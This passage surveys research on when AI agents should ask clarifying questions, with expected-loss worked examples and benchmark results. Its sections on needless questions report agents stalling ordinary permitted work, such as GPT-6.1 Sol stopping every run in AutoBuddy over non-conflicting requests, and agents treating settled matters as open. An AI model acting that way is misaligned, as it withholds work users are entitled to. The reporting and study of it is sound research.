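When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week. Horvitz argues more generally that, under uncertainty, it is better for a program to do less and get it right, because a partial result still helps the user and leaves less to undo.

Suppose the user certainly wants to make an appointment, and LookOut gives Tuesday a probability of 0.7. Opening the wrong day has a loss of 3, asking which day is right has a loss of 0.6, and showing the whole week has a loss of 0.5 because the user has to click on the day. Guessing Tuesday has an expected loss of 0.9, so the week view is best. LookOut should open Tuesday directly only if its probability is above 83 per cent. It should never ask, because picking a day from the week view is less trouble for the user than answering a question.

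A smaller service also helps when the doubt is about whether the user wants any service at all. With the red check mark from LookOut's manual mode, for example, users could hover over the icon to see what the program would have done. Suppose this mark loses 1 when the user wants the calendar, since they may overlook it and still have to click, and 0.2 when they don't. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8p. With the running example's other numbers, the best options are:

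| Probability that the user wants the calendar | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Do nothing |
| 0.06 to 0.50 | Show the mark |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | Ask |
| Above 0.90 | Open the calendar |

The mark replaces questions in the lower half of the old ask zone, where most questions would have gone to users who didn't want the calendar. Some users whom LookOut would otherwise have left alone also see the mark.

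A program that answers questions can cover several readings of a question at once instead of asking which one the user meant. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues put the question about Santa to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. With more than minimal reasoning, this model's direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, including REVOIR. The scoring didn't penalise length or material about readings the user hadn't meant, so the comparison favours long answers. Still, a reader can skip three lines about other versions more easily than they can answer a question about which film they meant.

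Responding to more than one possible meaning of a request, instead of asking which one the user intended, works for information because an extra answer does little harm, but it doesn't work for actions that exclude each other or can't be undone. For example, a travel agent program can show flights to both London in England and London in Ontario, but it shouldn't book both.

### Postponing the question

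LookOut lost little by waiting until the user had finished reading. But an agent that keeps working on a long task while it waits may build on a wrong assumption.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They express the idea as a limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on it)

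Suppose an answer is worth 1.5, and asking for it subtracts 0.6 now but only 0.2 in ten minutes, when the user's meeting ends. Asking now gives a net gain of 0.9. If 40 per cent of the agent's work in the meantime depends on the answer, the answer will be worth at most 0.9 by then. Waiting would therefore give a net gain of at most 0.7, so the agent should ask now. If only 10 per cent of the work depends on the answer, waiting could give a net gain of up to 1.15.

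To test this, Gulati and colleagues used 84 versions of tasks from which earlier researchers had removed some of the instructions. The missing part could concern the goal (such as the format of a report), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (which dates to include) or background knowledge. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas, in which agents use software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair code.

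The agents couldn't ask anything. Instead, the experimenters inserted the missing information at a set point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They did this at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions the same model needed on average with full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never received it. Three models from late 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 worked on MCP-Atlas only. In total there were more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

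| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
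| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The effect is clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where an answer 10 per cent of the way through the task was almost as good as full instructions and an answer at 70 per cent was useless. In one task, the user wanted data in a spreadsheet-ready format, and all three models chose the wrong file format by default. When they were told this at 10 per cent, they used the right format from the beginning. When they were told at the halfway point, two of the three had to discard several actions. By 90 per cent, all three had finished in the wrong format.

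Asking about missing inputs lost its value more gradually. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database and may find the right one without asking. Full instructions would have made this search unnecessary, but it isn't wasted.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their results support this only in some cases. When inputs were missing on MCP-Atlas, for example, the success rate was 0.25 with an answer 90 per cent of the way through the task and 0.33 with no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, even the latest answers about goals, inputs and constraints were better than no answer. But some of those tasks needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which hides part of any decline caused by later answers.

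The samples are also small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 on MCP-Atlas represents 14 successes dropping to 9 among 18 pairs of model and task. Early answers about missing goals had no visible effect in TheAgentCompany, where agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions. The safest reading is that an agent should ask early about a missing goal when its first steps depend on it, and that a late answer can still help.

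In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could decide whether and when to ask. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider both averages much too late for questions about goals. However, the evidence for an early deadline comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and an agent may need a few steps to discover that something is missing.

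### Searching before asking

The answer to a question is sometimes already in the user's files. Suppose LookOut can search old messages for a sign of what the user wants, and the search adds a loss of 0.1 and finds the answer 30 per cent of the time. If LookOut searches first and asks only when the search fails, its expected loss is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 for asking straight away.

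More generally, a search is worthwhile when the loss from searching is less than the search's chance of success times the loss it would avoid. Here, LookOut should search whenever the loss from its best other option exceeds 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, which happens when p is between 0.08 and 0.94. If the search fails and LookOut learns nothing new about the user's goal, it should ask only when p is between 0.15 and 0.90, as before, and otherwise go with its best guess.

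A failed search is evidence of whether another search is likely to work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* for agents that don't know one of a task's requirements. In their main example, an agent has to choose a supplier but doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

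The model divides time into periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. To ask a question, an agent sends a notification, which interrupts the manager. The agent can keep searching until the manager is available to answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds the requirement first. Wang and colleagues count the loss from each search, each notification, each answer and each period of delay. They assume that answers and successful searches are always correct.

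For an agent with no other work, the best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. One threshold sets how many failures it should accept before it asks. Another sets how many it should accept before it stops searching while a question is waiting. After asking, another search is worthwhile if

chance of success × (loss from an answer + expected loss from waiting) > cost of a search

In a numerical example, getting an answer from the person loses 1 and each period of delay loses 1. The person is available in half of all periods, so the expected wait is two periods, and a successful search avoids a total expected loss of 3. Each search loses 0.1. There is a 60 per cent chance that the requirement is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, so the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After four failures, the next search has a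 4.3 per cent chance of success and gains 0.043 × 3 = 0.13 on average, which is more than the 0.1 it loses. After five failures, another search would gain only 0.07, so the agent should wait for the person.

When the agent should ask depends on how much the notification bothers the person:

| Loss from the notification | Best time to ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
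| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

If the notification is a minor bother, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while the person is away. If it is a serious one, the agent makes a sixth search before asking, because a successful search would spare the person the notification. After asking, a sixth search would no longer be worthwhile, because the notification would already have bothered the person.

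### Why other work can bring a question forward

It seems natural that an agent with plenty of other work should be slower to ask, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose a single search reveals for certain whether the requirement is in the records, and the chance that it is there is 50 per cent. A search costs 0.1, the person is available half the time, and a notification, an answer and a period of delay each lose 1. The expected losses are:

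| Other work left | Search first, ask if it fails | Ask at once, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent can't search and work in the same period, so searching delays its other work, but it can work while the person is answering. An agent that still has to calculate each supplier's full price should therefore ask about the delivery time first, then do the calculation. One that has finished its calculations should check the old orders before asking anyone. The probability that the person has to answer is 75 per cent if the agent still has the calculation to do and 50 per cent if it doesn't.

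The difference of 0.05 is small, and in this example the effect occurs only when the chance that the records contain the requirement is between 42 and 52.5 per cent. But Wang and colleagues also solved cases with repeated searches, and in at least 88 per cent of them an extra unit of work increased the expected number of answers the person gave.

Being able to withdraw a question also lowers the agent's loss. If the agent with one unit of work had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first, and its loss would be 3.60. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, the loss falls to 3.55, and the person again answers more questions. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses somebody's time.

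### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person can answer only one question at a time, so one agent has to wait while the person answers the other.

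Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on a question's own urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer itself will always rank the right question first. In their counterexample, the person is always available, and a single search settles whether the answer is in the records. The search loses 0.01, while a notification and an answer lose 0.05 each.

| Task | Loss per period of delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
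|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first, for an expected loss of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for starting with B. When C is added, the person should start with B, for an expected loss of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A. A score based on each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would give the wrong order in one of them.

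The order reverses because C always needs the person. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, so B and C still need answers. If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, which leaves only C.

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They calculate the expected loss for each task alone and for every pair of tasks that share the person. The difference is the loss from the two tasks delaying each other. If the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait, with delay losses of 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a loss of 2. The policy uses the sum of these pairwise losses to choose which agents should search, work or ask.

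On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's average loss was 0.07 per cent above the optimum, and at worst 1.87 per cent. A version that ignored the delays agents cause each other averaged 1.24 per cent above the optimum, and at worst 21 per cent. The loss was 31 per cent above the optimum when agents always asked without searching, and 43 per cent above it when they searched once before every question. The policy relies on an estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set that estimate too low, the version that ignored other agents did slightly better.

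GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, also carried out sets of four purchasing tasks with a scripted manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5, the policy saved 11 per cent on average compared with the version that ignored other agents. The saving varied widely across the ten sets (standard deviation 27 percentage points). A search had a 24 per cent chance of success, too low to justify searching for the agent's own benefit alone. But a successful search also left the manager free for the other agents, so the policy had the agents search 3.6 times per set and ask 3 questions instead of 4. When the manager was always available and a search still cost 1.5, both versions asked every question at once, so the policy saved nothing.

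In these tasks, the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the requirement. But real records are often out of date, and an agent that trusts an old delivery limit may buy from the wrong supplier without anyone noticing.

An agent in the model also can't act on a guess and repair the result later. For the two coding agents, this option could matter more than the order of their questions. The agent with the sales report could assume the office's time zone, say so at the top, and recalculate if the user objects. The agent with the checkout could write the code for both discount rules, but it should get an answer before real customers use either.

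## How well people and AI models judge when to ask

Whether a program asks, acts, searches or waits depends on its estimate of p. Comparing expected losses leads to the best option only if that estimate is roughly right.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

Suppose LookOut reports p = 0.92 for messages where the user really wants the calendar 75 per cent of the time. Since 0.92 is above the upper threshold of 0.90, LookOut opens the calendar and loses 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 on average, while asking would have lost 0.6. Other errors have different effects:

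| Reported p | True p | What LookOut does | Expected loss | Best option | Its expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.75 | Open the calendar | 1.5 | Ask | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | Do nothing | 1.2 | Ask | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | Ask | 0.6 | Open the calendar | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Ask | 0.6 | Ask | 0.6 |

The error in the last row does no harm because both values are in the ask zone. LookOut loses at most 0.6 per message when it is too unsure and asks needlessly, but it can lose far more when it is too sure. For example, opening the calendar for users who never want it loses 5.4 more per message than asking would.

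The thresholds therefore need calibrated probabilities. To check calibration, a designer can group messages by their reported p and count how often the user wanted the calendar in each group. This takes a lot of data when a threshold is close to 0 or 1. If a program deletes documents without asking only when p is above 0.999, at most one deletion in 1,000 should be unwanted. But even if one in 100 were unwanted, the first 200 deletions would have a 13 per cent chance of including no mistakes.

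Calibration alone isn't enough for judging when to ask. If users want the calendar for 60 per cent of messages, a program that reports p = 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish those messages from the rest, so it has to ask about all of them.

### Classifier scores and stated confidence

A classifier such as LookOut's support vector machine gives each message a score, which isn't yet a probability. A common way to convert it is Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, which fits an S-shaped curve to messages with known answers:

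p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · score + b)))

With a = 2 and b = −1, for example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. The designer should choose a and b using messages that weren't used to train the classifier, because classifiers tend to be too confident about their training examples. If a is positive, the curve keeps the messages in the same order, so it can improve calibration but can't help the classifier distinguish between them.

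A program can ask a language model for a probability, as Dong and colleagues' agent does. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such probabilities on 135 partial case histories. For each history, five AI models divided 100 per cent among urgent care, non-urgent care, care at home and a request for more information. One model, Jev, returns probabilities directly, and the other four are general-purpose language models that wrote theirs in a reply.

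The researchers then compared each model's confidence in its first choice with how often that choice was right. The average gap ranged from 13 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash to 32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A baseline gave every patient the same probabilities, based on how common each option was in other cases. It was well calibrated, with a gap of only one point, but it was no use for triage.

In 37 of the 135 histories, the right choice was to ask for more information. The models chose this in between none and ten of them. You and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient, and the errors reversed:

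| How Jev decided | Questions omitted, out of 37 | Needless questions, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among four options | 34 | 1 |
| Separate yes-or-no question | 1 | 54 |
| Separate question, stricter threshold | 11 | 15 |

The best method depends on how bad failing to ask a needed question is compared with asking a needless one. The second method is best if the failure is more than about four times as bad, the first if it is less than about 0.6 times as bad, and the third in between. Medical triage probably calls for the second method, since a wrong recommendation can do much more harm than four unnecessary questions.

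The sample is small, though, and rewording the yes-or-no question changed 15 of the 135 decisions. The researchers also turned off or minimized the models' reasoning. More reasoning might improve the results, although it did little to help models notice ambiguous requests in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests.

### KnowNo and prediction sets

A program can also work with a set of plausible options instead of a single probability. KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed for robots, asks for help whenever more than one action remains plausible. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot proceeds as follows:

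1. A language model suggests four possible actions, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, E, for an action not on the list.
2. The language model picks a letter, and the program uses the probability it gives to each letter as that option's score.
3. The program removes every option whose score is below a cutoff.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

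The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The researchers collected 400 example situations with known right actions. If the user accepts an error rate of 15 per cent, the cutoff is roughly the score that the right action reached or exceeded in 85 per cent of those examples. With a cutoff of 0.3, the robot asks if the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, because both reach the cutoff. If they score 0.80 and 0.10, it heats the plastic bowl.

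The scores don't have to be calibrated. If a language model often gives the right action a low score, the cutoff falls, more options remain, and the robot asks more often. In tests with a kitchen robot, Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo chose the right plan about as often with GPT-3.5 as with Google's PaLM 2, at 87 per cent, but it asked in 86 per cent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67 per cent with PaLM 2. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples and the person answers correctly.

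The overall error rate is also an average. If 70 per cent of situations are so easy that the robot never fails, it can fail in half of the rest and still have an overall error rate of 15 per cent.

KnowNo lets the user set a target error rate, but not how much of a burden each question is. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 62 per cent of cases without help and in 87 per cent with KnowNo, which asked 67 questions per 100 cases. That is about 2.7 questions for each additional correct plan. Asking this often is worthwhile if a wrong plan is worse than having to answer 2.7 questions, but KnowNo would ask just as often if it weren't. At a given error rate, it also treats misplacing an apple as being as bad as putting a metal bowl in a microwave.

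*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision-maker to use such a set is not well defined. A program deciding whether to ask can't calculate an expected loss from the set alone, because the set shows which actions are still plausible but not how probable each one is. Dong and colleagues' agent estimates those probabilities and takes the downside of asking into account, but it lacks KnowNo's guarantee.

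### What makes people ask

People make this choice in ordinary conversation. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on it. In the first, 125 people read short scenes, such as a customer walking into a bar and asking what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, only the cocktails, or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind, and customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them.

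With the longer menu, participants chose to ask more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted (estimated effect 1.58 on the log-odds scale, 95 per cent interval 0.75 to 2.48). With the shorter menu, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked (−0.21, −0.99 to 0.58), but it made them more likely to list everything.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much the best available answer loses on average compared with the answer the bartender would give with full information. This is the same quantity as the expected value of perfect information. In their model, a short answer has a utility of 1 if it covers the right kind of drink and 0 if it doesn't. Listing everything has a utility of 1 − d, where d is the burden of the long answer. If q is the probability of the less likely kind, then

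expected regret = the smaller of q and d

probability of asking = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (expected regret − k)))

Here k is the expected regret at which people ask half the time, and τ controls how steeply the probability rises around it. The average estimates were 0.18 for k and 3.60 for τ. With the average estimates of q and d, the formulas give these approximate rates:

| Menu and customer | q | d | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
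|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long menu, unclear preference | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long menu, likely preference | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short menu, unclear preference | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short menu, likely preference | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

A bartender with a short menu can easily list everything, so it hardly matters which drink the customer wants. Horvitz's model has the same structure, but with a sharp threshold set by the burden of asking instead of a gradual rise. Versions of the model that left out either the uncertainty or the burden of the long answer predicted the participants' choices less well. The full model still did not account for participants' habit of picking whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

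The second experiment tested how people respond to instructions. In one scene, a friend in a small kitchen says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", and there are one, two or three closed cabinets. Some scenes risked a trivial mistake, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others a serious one, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. The researchers recruited 120 people, two of whom failed attention checks, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to choose each response.

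| Change in the scene | Change in rating for asking | Change in rating for acting |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to some | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From some uncertainty to more | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| From a trivial mistake to a serious one | +4.5 | −6.6 |

More uncertainty didn't make participants more likely to ask, which is consistent with people asking once uncertainty passes a threshold. A guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three. If asking is already better than guessing with two, a third cabinet doesn't change the best choice. The ratings for acting kept falling, but this may be partly because participants rated each cabinet separately. Someone willing to open any of them might give each one a lower rating when there were more.

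The results support the idea that people consider uncertainty and the consequences of mistakes when deciding whether to ask. However, both experiments used imagined scenes, and the researchers fitted the model only to the first experiment. They also didn't vary the burden of asking, so the results don't show whether people ask less when the other person is busy.

### Battleship with questions

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the Captain, searches for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of the other player, who can see the ships. The Captain has up to 40 shots and 15 questions per game.

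In 126 games played by 42 people, pairs who asked more questions tended to shoot more accurately. People and GPT-5 both asked about eight questions per game and spread them through the game. Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model from Meta, and GPT-4o, an older one from OpenAI, each asked more than 14. Llama-4-Scout used most of its questions before it started shooting. It could already have worked out the answers to 18.5 per cent of its questions, and GPT-4o could have done so for 14.6 per cent. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

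Asking fewer questions isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement here. Captains could ask up to 15 questions, and asking didn't use up a shot. A Captain who cared only about the score, and not about time or effort, would have kept asking as long as an answer could improve the next shot. People left about seven questions unused, perhaps because thinking of a good question was tiring.

Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models a rule close to the value of information. The program samples possible arrangements of the ships and has the language model suggest questions. It asks the most informative one if

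0.95 × expected chance of a hit after the answer > chance of a hit now

If the best shot now has a 40 per cent chance of hitting, for example, an answer that would raise it to 45 per cent is worth waiting for, since 0.95 × 45 = 42.75, but one that would raise it to 42 per cent is not. With this rule and better choices of questions and shots, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8 to 82 per cent. Better questions alone barely improved its aim, because it didn't make good use of the answers. The method also depends on being able to list the possible boards, and a user's possible wishes are much harder to list.

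### Questions that agents leave out

Unlike Battleship players, who know that the ships are hidden, an agent working for a user first has to notice that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching. A task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps.

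| Model | Database gaps never asked about | Needless database questions | Programming gaps never asked about | Needless programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

The first and third columns show shares of the gaps, and the other two show shares of the questions. With full information, the models completed 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they completed 5 to 39 per cent. On programming tasks, they completed 67 to 85 per cent with full information and 1 to 9 per cent when they had to ask. Missing a single gap was enough to fail a task.

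Many of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, it asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, down from 61 per cent with access. An agent that has to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps, even though early answers are often more useful.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on complete and incomplete versions of the same data-science tasks. In one task, the complete version told the agent to predict the number of bicycle rentals, while the incomplete version told it to predict "value", which could have meant either of two columns in the data. When the agents had no one to ask, they predicted the wrong column in 39 to 63 per cent of the ambiguous tasks and almost never told the user that there was a choice.

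The researchers then allowed one question per task, with a prompt that either encouraged or discouraged questions. With the discouraging prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94 per cent of the ambiguous columns and asked nothing when the instructions were complete, which is close to ideal. But in tasks that didn't say how the predictions would be scored, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5 per cent of cases with the same prompt, and GPT-5.4 never asked. The encouraging prompt led to more of the right questions but also more needless ones. No combination of model and prompt worked well on both kinds of task.

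Agents do better when the task makes it obvious that information is missing. *PSEBench* (2026) contains 1,362 reports of medical safety incidents, each with a fact missing. The Claude models, GPT-5.5 and most of the Gemini models asked roughly one question per report. DeepSeek-R1 and several smaller models often asked none. Llama-3.1-8B usually asked at least four, but few were about the missing fact.

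### Questions that agents don't need to ask

Agents that leave out necessary questions also ask unnecessary ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 per cent, while no other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Across all tasks and models, the agents asked 609 questions:

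| What the question was about | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| A requirement the user had left out | 24% |
| A requirement the user had already stated | 53% |
| Neither | 23% |

About three-quarters of the questions therefore filled no gap. If each question loses 0.6, as in the calendar example, the total loss is about 2.5 for each useful question. Some questions about stated requirements may have been requests for confirmation, though. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78 per cent of runs when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16 per cent when the user told them to go ahead.

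Needless questions also come from treating a settled matter as open. If a complete guest list doesn't include Anna, she isn't invited, so there is no reason to ask. In *ClosureBench* (2026), agents had to reject a claim when a complete source ruled it out. Three models, including DeepSeek's Flash and Pro, asked for more information in over 20 per cent of such cases, and Llama Scout did so in over 45 per cent.

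A needless question can also stop the work altogether. *AutoBuddy* (2026) simulates an office in which agents find and carry out tasks without being told to. Two requests on the same day often concerned the same account, and some agents mistook them for conflicting instructions and stopped to ask which to follow. On three such tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol stopped in every run and scored 0.2 out of 1, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the work and scored 1.0 every time.

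Whether a model asks too much or too little seems to depend on the task and the prompt as much as on the model, so it would be wrong to attribute either fault to one company's models in general. GPT-5.4 left out about three-quarters of the necessary questions in HiL-Bench, but *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, found that its predecessor GPT-5.2 was unusually prone to asking too much. An AI judge found this fault in 38 per cent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. On a related set of tasks from Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

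### Questions that could change a plan

A missing fact isn't always worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers or nurses, in which only a simulated manager knew certain facts. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, and the agent's records mention neither deadline. The two deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. The best plan already meets the second.

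To find out which facts matter, the researchers calculated the best plan with and without each one. In a task about blending sweets, new prices for two syrups each lowered the profit. Only one of them changed the best recipe, so that was the price worth asking about. Knowing the other would only have told the agent that profits were down.

The agents could hardly tell the two kinds of fact apart. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered before submitting their first plan, and 32 to 41 per cent of the matching facts that didn't matter. A fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. When the agents had to ask, 58 to 98 per cent of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one group of large tasks,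 GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11 and still learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

The test is harder than real life in that the manager ignores general questions such as "Any other constraints?", which a colleague would probably answer. It also measures a fact's importance by the worst case, regardless of the fact's probability. On that measure, whether the user wants the calendar always has a value of 4, even at p = 0.05, where perfect information is worth only 0.2. But a fact that can't change the best plan isn't worth asking about, whatever its probability.

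Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the manager in 79 sessions. When people replied to an unworkable plan, they rejected it without giving the missing fact 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated manager. Tests with simulated users can therefore make guessing first and relying on corrections look easier than it is. For their main results, the researchers adjusted the simulated manager to reply more like the people in the study.

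### Training models to ask and checking their questions

Prompts alone don't seem to fix these errors. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer.

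Other training results are encouraging. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a medium-sized model for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The model improved at both and completed more tasks, including kinds it hadn't practised. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on about 86 per cent of vague instructions in a standard test, and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, vague and clear. However, a reward that suits one group of users may make the model ask too much or too little for another.

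When a decision follows fixed rules, ordinary software can check whether a question is necessary. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) does this for medical risk scores, which add up points for a patient's age, symptoms and test results. A language model reads the doctor's notes, and a separate program asks about a missing item only if the answer could change the decision. For example, suppose a patient has 4 points and the missing item is worth at most 2. If every total from 4 to 6 leads to the same treatment, the program doesn't ask.

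| Method | Questions per case | Questions that couldn't change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing item | 1.78 | 48% |
| Let a language-model agent decide | 0.99 | 9.5% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the decision | 0.92 | 0% |

All three methods reached the right decision in more than 99 per cent of cases. The agent came close to the fixed rule, which suggests that language models can judge fairly well whether to ask when the task shows exactly what is missing and how it affects the decision. Everyday requests rarely show this, so a program applying the same check to a calendar or a folder of files would first have to work out what the user might have left unsaid.
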